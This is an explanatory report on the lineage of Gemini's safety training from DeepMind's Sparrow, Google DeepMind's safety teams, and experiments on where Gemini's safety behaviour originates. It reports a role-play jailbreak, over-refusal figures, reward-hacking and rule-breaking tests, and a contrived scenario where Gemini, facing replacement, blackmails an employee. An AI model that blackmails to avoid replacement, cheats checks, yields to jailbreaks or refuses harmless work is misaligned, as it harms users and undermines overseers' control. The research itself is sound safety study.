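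The *Gemini* report credits other laboratories for its training methods. It cites Anthropic's 2022 assistant for RLHF, and it cites Constitutional AI for revising responses according to written policies. It cites Constitutional AI again, along with LaMDA, on balancing goals such as creativity, factuality and safety. Sparrow would also have been a relevant citation there, since its main experiment measured whether one chatbot could become more helpful and less harmful at once.

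These omissions are informative because Google was willing to credit a competitor. If the team had deliberately built on Sparrow, it would have had no obvious reason to name Anthropic and leave out its own colleagues. But an engineer could have reused Sparrow's instructions for raters, or remembered which instructions had confused them, without needing to cite anything.

### Rules and ratings

Google attributed Gemini's safety policies to its established approach to product safety, and the policies' contents are consistent with that. Like Sparrow's rules, the policies cover hate speech, harassment and medical advice. They also cover instructions for making weapons, whereas raters found gaps in Sparrow's specific harm rules, including dangerous information.

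Sparrow's rules also barred it from giving financial advice or claiming to have feelings. The *Gemini* report names neither among its policy areas. Google dealt with financial advice partly through the privacy notice for the Gemini apps, which told people not to rely on responses as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Someone asking for financial advice may never have read that notice, whereas Sparrow's rule was meant to change the answer itself.

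Both projects drew on the 2021 survey of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind. Glaese and colleagues used it to identify harms for Sparrow's rules to cover, and ten of the survey's 23 authors also co-wrote the Sparrow paper. The Google DeepMind team that assessed Gemini 1.0 used the survey along with other research, and Google then designed tests for the risks it had identified. The survey's influence on Gemini is therefore better documented than that of Sparrow's rules, and the survey could explain some of the similarity between the two lists.

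Google used its types of harm to guide which prompts it collected for Gemini 1.0. Gemini's raters compared whole responses, rather than judging them against one rule at a time as Sparrow's raters had.

Gemini's team did ask raters narrow questions when testing how well the model followed complicated requests. The team split each request into separate instructions, and raters checked them one by one. For a 100-word poem about Warsaw that never names the city, a rater might check the length, the subject and whether the name was left out. The chatbot running on Gemini Pro followed 77.8% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 38.5% of requests. The team didn't credit this method to Sparrow, and the test measured obedience to users rather than safety.

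Google may have decided against collecting safety ratings rule by rule partly because of the work involved. DeepMind had needed people to attack each of Sparrow's rules in a single language. Google was extending its chatbot to more than 40 languages, and 20 types of harm in 40 languages would have made 800 combinations, not counting images. Glaese and colleagues had also predicted that their rule model would need more work before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules.

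### Combining the scores

Sparrow's rule and preference models scored responses on different scales, so DeepMind adjusted each score using its running average and spread before adding them. Because raters had judged each rule separately, developers could later give one rule more weight than another without collecting new ratings.

A general reward model trained on mixed comparisons offers less of this control. It is unclear how much Google had with Gemini 1.0, because the model card in the *Gemini* report mentions "multi-objective reward models" without explaining them. These may have had separate outputs for safety and helpfulness, which would be closer to Sparrow's design. Glaese and colleagues also called their training "multi-objective", but the term is common in reinforcement learning and doesn't point to Sparrow in particular.

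Gemini 2.5 is the closest match to Sparrow because its reward combined human preferences with a critic's grades, much as Sparrow's reward combined preferences with rules. Sparrow's rule model and Gemini's critic also receive their criteria as text.

DeepMind trained Sparrow's rule model on people's verdicts about each rule. Those verdicts were the most original part of Sparrow, but Google's critic does not use them. Constitutional AI, which also relies on a model's judgement, is at least as likely as Sparrow to be the critic's source, and Google has credited it for another part of Gemini's training.

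### Attacks by people and by models

DeepMind prompted Chinchilla to write hostile questions for Sparrow, using a method that Ethan Perez and others at DeepMind had published earlier in 2022. Four of Perez's co-authors also co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

Google's description of automated red teaming for Gemini 2.5 cites Perez's work and two papers from 2024. This is the best evidence that DeepMind's early chatbot research influenced Gemini's training, because Google used the attacks to build training sets as well as tests. But the technique didn't originate with Sparrow, and the citation shows only that Google knew the earlier research, not that its engineers followed the same steps.

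Google's system is also more elaborate. Chinchilla generated its questions from fixed prompts, whereas the copies of Gemini that attack Gemini 2.5 use their scores to improve. Glaese and colleagues had proposed something similar as future work, in which a "league" of simulated users would be trained to probe different aspects of the chatbot's behaviour. They cited a 2019 paper led by Oriol Vinyals, whose team at DeepMind had trained a league of programs to play the computer game StarCraft II. Vinyals later became one of Gemini's two overall technical leads, so the idea could have reached Gemini through him rather than through Sparrow.

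Like Sparrow, Gemini is tested by people who try to make it fail. Sparrow's raters all lived in the UK, but 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 prompts and conversations to test Gemini Advanced, according to the *Gemini* report. In separate exercises on the developer version, testers examined whether failures affected some demographic groups more than others.

### Search and sources

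Sparrow wrote a search query and answered from a single short passage, whereas Gemini 1.0 wrote short pieces of code that could call several tools, and it could react to the results before answering. On a test of questions about current events, a version of Gemini trained to use tools scored 70.8%, compared with 39.2% for an early version without tools.

The *Gemini* report compares one of its goals, answering questions from supplied passages with detailed citations, to DeepMind's earlier work on GopherCite. Eight of GopherCite's eleven authors also wrote the Sparrow paper. Post-training raised Gemini's score for keeping to the supplied sources from 40% to 60%. The report links Gemini to GopherCite only through this goal and doesn't say that the training used GopherCite's method.

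Google has since put Gemini into AI Overviews and AI Mode, two features of its search engine. As a search company, Google had its own reasons to connect a chatbot to search, and LaMDA used a search tool before Sparrow did.

### Where Sparrow's authors went

Sparrow and Gemini have much more in common in their staff than in their citations. Matching names between the two papers finds 22 of Sparrow's 34 authors among the contributors to Gemini 1.0, or 23 if the common name Fan Yang refers to the same person:

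| Role in Gemini 1.0 | Sparrow authors |
|---|---|
| Programme leads | Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Lead, human data | Amelia Glaese |
| Core contributors | Martin Chadwick, Charlie Chen, Ramona Comanescu, Nicholas Fernando, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Maribeth Rauh, Phoebe Thacker, Maja Trębacz, Boxi Wu |
| Contributors | John Aslanides, Vlad Firoiu, Doug Fritz, Rory Greig, Geoffrey Irving, William Isaac, John Mellor, Jaume Sanchez Elias, Jonathan Uesato, Laura Weidinger |

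Google defined core contributors as people with a significant impact throughout the project, while contributors were only partly involved.

Glaese's role is the most suggestive. She was one of Sparrow's two technical leads and helped build its rule model, then ran Gemini's human data team. Chadwick, Thacker and Trębacz all worked on collecting Sparrow's ratings. They would have learned which questions raters misunderstood and how to explain a difficult task, and they could have used that knowledge on Gemini without mentioning Sparrow.

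The two projects also had similar policies for protecting raters. DeepMind's policy was to pay Sparrow's raters at least a living wage, and it let them skip distressing rules. Google required its suppliers to pay the local living wage and limited how long raters could spend on harmful images each day. Google said its guidelines came from Google DeepMind, which had based them on advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies.

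Other evidence in the contributor list weakens the case for Sparrow's influence. Neither Jilin Chen, the overall lead for safety, nor the two people who led tool use were Sparrow authors. At least four of the LaMDA paper's first ten authors are also in the *Gemini* list, including Heng-Tze Cheng, who co-led research for the Gemini app. If shared staff can carry methods between projects, they could have brought LaMDA's methods to Gemini as easily as Sparrow's.

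Some of Sparrow's central figures later left Google. By 2024 Glaese was publishing with OpenAI, where she co-wrote SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that Google has since used on Gemini. Trębacz also went to OpenAI, as did Nat McAleese, Sparrow's other technical lead. Irving joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Hendricks, Comanescu and Aslanides were still listed as contributors to Gemini 2.5.

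Both of Sparrow's technical leads had therefore left before Google released Gemini 2.5, the version whose reward most resembles their design. Colleagues who stayed could have brought the idea to Gemini, or Google could have arrived at it independently.

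## How safety work on Gemini is divided between teams

Several teams have shared the safety work on Gemini. Some trained the model, some tested it, and one mostly studied the risks of AI systems that did not exist yet. That last team published more than the people doing Gemini's safety training, so the papers outsiders know best came from researchers who, until recently, mostly stayed out of that training.

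### One organisation, three teams

In 2024 Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organisation. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a summary of news coverage, lists harmful medical advice and amplified bias among the problems the organisation was meant to tackle, so its work wasn't limited to distant risks.

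*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) names three teams at the company. Gemini Safety did the safety training for then-current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for aligning AI with people who hold different values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) worked on catastrophic risks from future systems. One of ASAT's two branches did alignment research, and the other, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous abilities.

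ASAT nearly doubled in size, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. It then had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted as a member. Those figures exclude people working on present-day safety, and Google isn't known to have published the size of Gemini Safety.

A reader asked in 2024 why ASAT did so little on practical defences, such as safety training and red teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses). A member of the team replied that Google DeepMind did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, and that Gemini Safety did much of the automated red teaming. The company seldom published it because most of the effort went into making existing research techniques work in practice, which doesn't make for interesting papers.

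Any reuse of Sparrow in Gemini's training would have been work of this kind, which helps explain why it is hard to trace. But the boundary between the teams wasn't strict. Several ASAT projects also aimed at techniques that researchers could test on current models, and a Gemini Safety intern was lead author on one paper about weaknesses in safety training.

It is unclear how much of this structure survives. An undated profile of Anca Dragan on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI lists her as director of AI Safety and Alignment. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still described ASAT as the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk, and mentioned working with "Gemini teams" without naming them.

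### Reviewing the model and the product

Other groups decided what to test Gemini for and whether a product was ready. The fullest public description of their roles covers Gemini 1.0:

| Work | Who did it | Part of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Gemini Safety, as of 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | ASAT | Google DeepMind |
| Assessment of the model's benefits and risks | Responsible Development and Innovation team | Google DeepMind |
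| Review of that assessment | Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind |
| Assessment of each product before launch | AI Principles team | Central Google |
| Child-safety prompts and judgements | Specialists in Trust and Safety | Central Google |
| Assurance tests | An unnamed group outside the development team | Not stated |

The model assessment covered what people might do with Gemini wherever it was deployed. The Responsible Development and Innovation team looked at violent and sexual content, harm to children and unfair portrayals of social groups, and then designed tests for them. The team also considered whether someone could use Gemini's understanding of images and video for surveillance.

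The AI Principles team assessed finished products, such as the paid chatbot Gemini Advanced, and its questions depended on who would use them. A model that will write a flat-Earth landing page may be acceptable in a tool for studying conspiracy theories but not in an app for teenagers. The changes Google listed after product reviews were mostly outside the model: clearer explanations of what the chatbot was for, reminders to check its answers, ways for users to report problems, and filters that were on by default for business customers. Google also ran extra safety tests on data typical of business customers.

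A reviewer could make a product safer without affecting Gemini's training. The tests were more likely to lead to changes in the model's weights. For example, poor results on hostile image prompts led Google to work on safety measures specifically for images.

### Tests kept from the developers

Google used two kinds of internal safety test. Developers ran development evaluations throughout training to find problems and see whether their fixes worked. A group outside the development team ran assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone, to inform release decisions.

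The separation guards against overfitting, in which a model learns the test instead of the skill the test is supposed to measure. Suppose Google writes 2,000 harmful prompts and gives half to the developers. At first the model breaks the policy on 10% of the prompts in each half. The developers study the model's failures on their half, add training examples and reduce the rate there to 2%. The other group then tests the model on the hidden half and finds a rate of 6%. The model has improved only half as much on the hidden prompts as on the developers' prompts, because some of the new training taught it about particular prompts.

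Google's assurance group gave the developers only broad findings from its hidden prompts. It might tell them that the model was weak on harassment, but not which prompts had caused the failures. If the developers received every failed prompt, they could train on those prompts, and the next result would be misleadingly good.

This arrangement can't catch a harm that neither prompt set covers. For the text tests, human testers collected starting examples, a language model turned them into many more prompts in 12 languages, and people filtered and rewrote them. The team divided the prompts into development and assurance sets only after these steps, so if nobody had thought of bad scuba advice, it would probably have been missing from both. Google also used outside groups that designed their own tests, which gave other people a chance to notice the gap.

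Google ran its safety-policy tests on every post-trained version of Gemini it released in its products. It tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, only in selected versions with new or greater capabilities. Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, defended a similar distinction in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that a model's abilities grow fairly smoothly, so developers can roughly predict them, but that its tendency to misbehave can shift sharply after a small change in post-training.

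Shah said that before any launch, Google tests for behavior such as writing suicide notes and inciting violence. If the results are bad enough, he said, "we won't launch that model". Google isn't known to have published how bad the results would have to be.

### Reorganisations since the merger

Google's Responsible AI teams, which do these reviews, remained in its research division, outside Google DeepMind, after the 2023 merger. Google moved them into Google DeepMind in April 2024 to bring them closer to where it built its models, according to Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024). Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams* reported that Sundar Pichai also promised clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

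Google had already sent other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of the company's services. One was probably Responsible Innovation, the group of about 30 people that Jen Gennai had founded and led. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article based on anonymous sources and a company spokesman, reported that Google transferred 90% of the group to Trust and Safety after Gennai left the role. Trust and Safety was part of the global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy.

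Google DeepMind also took over management of the Gemini app, so by August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu was responsible for both the model's training and the chatbot's success with the public.

That month's leadership change also tied Google DeepMind more closely to the rest of the company. Demis Hassabis had been its chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu runs it as a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai, Nolan wrote. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's two overall technical leads, left to help found a company with Jeff Dean. Noam Shazeer, another Gemini leader, had gone to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) described AI leadership concentrating at Google's headquarters, though Google said London remained an important hub. London staff were shocked and wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence, according to Fortune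 (2026).

Later in August, news broke that Google was about to move an "AI responsibility" team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email and message-board discussions.

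Team members feared they would lose access to the developers' work and no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

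Google also gave closeness as the reason for its 2024 move, but that time it meant closeness to the people building models. The two moves may not have involved the same staff, and it is unclear whether the 90 people included the Responsible Development and Innovation team that assessed Gemini 1.0. Still, if being near the developers helped reviewers in 2024, reviewers who are moved away from them should lose some of that benefit.

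The move could help, because reviewers who don't report to the head of Gemini may find it easier to criticise the model. Google gave its assurance tests to a separate group for the same reason. But the reviewers would now belong to a division whose job includes presenting Google favourably to governments. The separation also partly existed already. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated profile of a Google DeepMind vice-president, puts legal affairs, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance" under him.

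### ASAT turns towards Gemini

ASAT was moving closer to the developers while Google was moving reviewers away from them. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team had historically avoided work that was a current priority for Gemini, because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. ASAT had preferred ideas that might still work on systems far more capable than people.

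The ASAT member who answered the reader in 2024 had argued that most of the work of making a current product safe has little to do with problems such as an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers. The researcher estimated that working only on practical safety would slow progress on those problems by perhaps a factor of ten. The researcher still wanted ASAT to do some practical work, because real models reveal problems nobody would have thought of, and because the team would one day have to put its own research into practice.

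ASAT now gives three reasons for doing much more of it. One is that today's models are probably similar to the future systems that will substantially speed up AI research. If so, a technique that makes Gemini more honest has a good chance of working on those systems too, and testing it now is better than theorising about systems that don't exist yet.

Another reason for safety researchers to work on Gemini is that early decisions may shape later ones. Shah and Farquhar give the example of whether people can read a model's written reasoning. If developers get used to training methods that make it unreadable, they may find it hard to go back. To influence that choice, researchers have to work on the models for which Google is making it.

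ASAT also wants to prepare for the possibility of very fast progress. If a Gemini model only a generation or two away does much of the research that produces its successors, that model's faults matter directly, and a safety method that is ready five years later would come too late for it.

The argument about similarity is the easiest to doubt. Sparrow's racist poems and Gemini 1.0's failures on image prompts both showed that good behaviour on one kind of prompt can fail to carry over to another, even within one model. A future system could differ from Gemini much more than a poem differs from a factual answer. The argument about speed doesn't have this weakness, because if it is right, a near-future Gemini is itself the system ASAT needs to align.

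ASAT's new approach is called Deep Alignment. Its researchers look for projects that seem likely to also help with future systems, then work with Gemini teams to get them into production. The three studies that Shah and Farquhar list under Deep Alignment are experiments on training rather than changes to a released model.

Frontier Safety work has also spread beyond ASAT. In 2024 ASAT did much of this work itself, including tests on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. By 2026 it was assessing severe risks with many teams across Google.

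### Why good ideas get stuck

Shah told Wiblin that his team already has plenty of ideas for making Gemini safer and that the hard part is getting them into the model. Google has to produce a single set of weights, run on one system, that follows instructions, speaks many languages, responds quickly, behaves safely and meets what he guessed were about a hundred requirements in all. A change meant to help meet one requirement can unexpectedly make the model worse at others.

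Suppose a safety change has a 1% chance of harming any particular requirement, and there are 100 requirements. If the risks are independent, the chance that it harms at least one is about 63%. When that happens, the safety researcher has to find the damage, persuade the team responsible for that requirement that it is small, or start again. Google's trouble with over-refusal in Gemini 2.0 fits this description.

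A researcher can test a new method on a small model and report that it reduced harmful answers. The team that owns Gemini also needs to know whether the method makes the model worse at Japanese or slower to respond. Shah advises people who want Google to adopt their work to explain exactly what the company should do and why it won't hurt anything else.

This also affects hiring. He said that over the previous year or two ASAT had increasingly needed people willing to "do the obvious thing and land it", as the work came to involve more software engineering and less research for its own sake. Good research judgement still mattered, partly because somebody has to build the tests that show whether a change worked.

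Wiblin asked whether such a fragile process would make it hard to respond to a new danger. Shah agreed to some extent. He said Google could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time because each takes so long. For urgent problems, Google mostly relies on filters outside the model, which are much easier to update and can target particular prompts, though they can't solve everything.

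Based on his account, research is likely to reach the systems around Gemini before it reaches the model's weights. His account also suggests that a method can go unused in Gemini for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A slow process occasionally helps, because a change that seems obviously good can later look like a mistake. Shah recalled that around 2023, people liked the idea of adding more safety research to a model's pre-training data so that the model could later help with such research. By 2025 opinion had reversed, and many researchers wanted to remove that material because a model might learn from it to imitate malicious AI systems or discover how developers plan to catch misbehavior. Shah used this example to argue against binding safety commitments, but it is also in tension with his confidence that the team knows what to do.

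### Safety staff and product deadlines

Many people who worry about AI think progress is slow simply because companies put safety second when it gets in the way of a product. Wiblin put a version of this to Shah, saying that such people tend to see AI companies as adversaries. Shah thinks they would do better to treat the companies as apathetic. He said Google DeepMind does care, noting that it has funded a team working on the safety of advanced AI since before he joined, which it didn't have to do. But its staff are busy, and a safety proposal that creates work for a hundred other people will probably wait.

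The difference may not matter much to a user. If the launch date is fixed and safety changes are slow, the launch goes ahead without them, even if nobody wanted that. Shah told the critics why safety work gets delayed, but didn't show that the delays are acceptable.

The delays and departures of 2026 have probably increased the pressure since Shah spoke. He had also cited Hassabis's interest in safety from the company's founding as evidence that the company cares about it, and eight months later Hassabis gave up daily control. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, has some background in safety as a co-author of the Sparrow paper, but he took over when a model was already late.

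The best test of whether safety staff are subordinate is what happens when they object. Google launched Bard in 2023 after reviewers had advised against it. Shah's description of pre-launch tests suggests a firmer rule by 2025, at least for the harms those tests cover. Google also restricted Gemini 4 Argon at first, even though a major release was already months late, which suggests that deadlines don't always take priority. But the restriction lasted only weeks, and Google hasn't said which team asked for it.

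*Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes an attempt to make the company's ethical commitments "hold under pressure". The employee campaigned against sales to US immigration and security agencies and then against a military AI deal. The dispute was about Google's customers, so it provides little evidence of how the company trains Gemini, but it shows that one employee thought organising a campaign was the best way to influence such decisions.

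Nearly all of this evidence comes from current or former Google employees. Shah and Farquhar were also recruiting through their July 2026 post, which gives them a reason to make ASAT sound effective. Staff who object to a reorganisation may have their own reasons to expect the worst. Shah's admission that Google can make only a few safety changes at a time is his most useful, because it makes both his employer and his own team look less capable.

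## Experiments on where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

Two earlier Google DeepMind projects fit Shah's point that safety ideas are easier to find than to get into a model. Both changed Gemini's behaviour in tests, but neither is known to have reached a released model. In 2026 the company's interpretability team, which mainly studies how models work internally, investigated which stage of training produces Gemini's good and bad behaviour. Safety researchers need to know this to decide which stage to change.

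### Two earlier attempts to change Gemini

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal states as the model processes text. They trained the vector with a method called BIDPO, using questions that each had a correct and an incorrect answer. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and subtracting it does the opposite. The model's weights stay the same, so developers could train a vector with little compute and replace it quickly.

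The training questions were 256 items from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The researchers also used those questions in two more ordinary ways. They put them in the prompt as worked examples, and they used them for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Partway through the project, Google updated Gemini 1.5:

| Method | Score on original Gemini 1.5 Flash | Score after the update |
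|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 75% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 79% | 95% |
| BIDPO steering vector | about 91% | 93% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

BIDPO easily beat the worked examples on the original model but lost to them after the update, because the updated model was much better at learning from its prompt. A team elsewhere in Google had strongly preferred the steered model for its own purposes, but after the update the team strongly preferred a model with written instructions. Google DeepMind then ended the project.

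Some of the early success was also illusory. An apparent improvement at recognising made-up answers came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. The researchers also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA, so the vector may have made Gemini better at spotting patterns in the test.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) changed Gemini's weights instead. They noted that a model often behaves well until the user adds something irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Flash might refuse to explain how to make a drug, then comply when the user asks it to play a boastful genius who never turns down a challenge. A prompt that gets around safety training like this is called a jailbreak. Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, follows the same pattern.

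The main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the model's refusal of the plain request, then fine-tunes the model to give the same refusal when the request is wrapped in the role-play. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, and if Google changes its policy, the latest model's refusals provide up-to-date examples. A variant, activation consistency training (ACT), makes the model's internal states on the two prompts more alike.

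The researchers compared both with SFT on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The jailbreak figures come from a test called ClearHarm, and the last column covers harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks:

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
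|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| SFT on an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The test included only 105 harmless requests, all chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary users would have noticed much less of a change. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix the over-refusals, but they didn't test this. Google had just made reducing over-refusals a priority for Gemini 2.5, so it would have had good reason to hesitate to use BCT.

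BCT reduced sycophancy only slightly, raising the share of questions on which Flash resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%. A comparison in the same experiment was more relevant to the later research. When Irpan and colleagues trained Flash on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, the effects went well beyond how it handled mistaken users. Flash's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas training on its own responses left it at 89.1%.

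### Gemini without reinforcement learning

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the interpretability team took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT, on Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages. If those later stages made the models much safer, the released versions should have behaved better.

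The team used five groups of tests, with autoraters judging much of the behaviour:

| Test | What the model faced | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV | A task with strong pressure to reach a target and a rule in the way | Breaking the rule |
| Alignment dilemmas | One-prompt scenarios adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Making the wrong decision |
| Refusal | Harmful prompts, and harmless ones that looked harmful | Unsafe responses and over-refusals |
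| Reward hacking | A programming problem, scored by a timing script the model was not allowed to edit | Cheating to get a better time |
| User logs | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's site for developers | Various unwanted behaviours in the reasoning or the response |

On the dilemmas, the team also measured how often a model seemed to realise that it was in a test.

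Google DeepMind published the scores as bar charts and called the two versions "remarkably similar" across the tests. It concluded that pre-training and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, though the researchers had expected a different result. They limited the claim to Gemini and warned that it might not hold for later versions.

On reward hacking, the versions that had skipped reinforcement learning behaved much like the released ones. This is especially surprising because reinforcement learning rewards high scores however the model gets them, which makes it the obvious place for a model to learn to cheat. Those versions may have learned to cheat from examples written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning.

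The title of Google's post attributes the safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the experiment didn't separate SFT from pre-training. One reader asked how the models had scored before any SFT, a comparison that would show how much SFT contributed. Another asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the production run. The post describes the data only as the Gemini mixture. If the data or settings differed, that difference in SFT could have hidden a real effect of reinforcement learning.

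Similar scores are also weak evidence when a test is noisy. The team warned that many of the problems its autoraters flagged in the user logs were probably false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, an autorater wrongly flags 1,000 of the 50,000 responses from each model. If one model misbehaves 50 times and the other 100 times, the totals are 1,050 and 1,100. The second model misbehaves twice as often, but the gap between the totals is small enough to be due to chance.

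One reader objected that Google's post-training team might simply be "bad at safety RL", in which case the result would reflect a weakness in how Google does reinforcement learning and would be weak evidence about what the method can do. The same reader thought the audits might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects most.

Research on other models offers some support for both Google's finding and the objection. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. SFT changed the answers quickly. In a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training.

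Preference training after SFT usually had less effect, though one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues traced the generally weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses tended to express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, the same kind of training could change a model's answers substantially.

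Something similar could explain Google's result. If few of the comparisons behind Gemini's reward concerned safety, or if both responses in a typical pair were already safe, reinforcement learning would have had little effect on Gemini's safety behaviour. It might still change that behaviour with different data.

### Deleting bad examples

If SFT gives Gemini a bad habit, the simplest remedy is to find the examples that show the habit and delete them before training. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, reports that this often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three habits:

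- **Date confusion:** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The team gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed doubt.
- **Blackmail:** In an adapted version of a well-known test scenario, a model handling a company's email faces replacement and has access to compromising information about an employee. The team called the scenario "highly contrived" and counted how often Gemini used the information as a threat.
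- **Negative emotion:** The team repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong, and an autorater scored the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

To find the source of these habits, the team compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, whose training data is public. After SFT, Flash had the habits, but Olmo didn't show date confusion or blackmail. The models differ in their pre-training, SFT prompts and SFT responses, so the team began swapping these components.

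The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original set for Olmo, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team then trained the pre-trained version of Flash on each set, so the four runs differed only in which models had written the responses.

Flash kept its date confusion and tendency to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but lost both when it was trained on the original Olmo responses. In the Kimi and GLM runs, too, the student's scores tended to follow the teacher's. So pre-training did not make either behaviour permanent, and both could appear without Google's own SFT prompts.

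However, the student didn't simply copy its teacher. The teachers consistently scored higher than their students for date confusion, but the students scored higher for blackmail.

### The 734 date prompts

The team next looked for the training responses that cause date confusion. For example, if a user asks Gemini to summarise a memo dated March 2026, it might write the summary but remark that the memo comes from the future, or consider in its reasoning whether the request is fictional. An obvious guess is that Gemini learned this from examples that mention dates.

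An autorater found 734 prompts, out of the 10,000, for which the Gemini response or the Olmo response mentioned a date. The team changed or deleted the responses to those prompts, and trained Flash again each time. In this simplified table, "Olmo" means the original responses in Olmo's training data:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Did Flash doubt the date? |
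|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo | No |

Changing the teacher for the 734 prompts, only about 7% of the data, was enough to remove or introduce date confusion. The number of Gemini responses Flash saw doesn't fully explain this. When the team mixed the two teachers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so replacing a random 7% should have made little difference.

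Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect, probably because it removes the bad examples without replacing them with better ones. The Olmo responses give Flash hundreds of examples of an assistant that treats dates normally. Without them, Flash learns to handle dates as Gemini would from the 9,266 other responses, all written by Gemini. The team described this as neighbouring behaviour that "leaks in" to fill the gap.

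The researchers don't know exactly how the leak happens. They began with several explanations, and the experiments weakened some of them:

| Explanation | How the habit would survive a filter | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the habit | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher passes on traits through unrelated text | Unlikely, since this is thought to need a teacher and student with the same starting weights, and 3.1 Pro and Flash had different ones |
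| A Gemini character from pre-training | The examples remind the model that it is Gemini, and it acts like the Gemini it has read about | Unlikely in its simplest form, since the three habits behaved differently |
| A character inferred during SFT | The remaining examples suggest an assistant that would also have the habit | Weak support |
| The choice of prompts | The prompts are odd, or don't settle how to behave | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail |
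| Fixed in pre-training | Any SFT data would produce the habit | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

Date confusion may also be less specific to Google's models than the study assumes. In a quick test, a reader of Google DeepMind's post found that two models from Gemma, Google's openly available model family, showed only slightly more doubt about the date than a Qwen model did. The test was informal and used different models, so it doesn't affect the swap results.

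### Blackmail and distress

Blackmail followed the same pattern with a different set of prompts. An autorater found 540 prompts to which one of the teachers had responded by playing a role. Flash blackmailed when it was trained on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest, but did not when the team swapped the teachers. As before, deleting the prompts made almost no difference. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play along with fictional situations, and that Flash picks up this tendency from its teacher.

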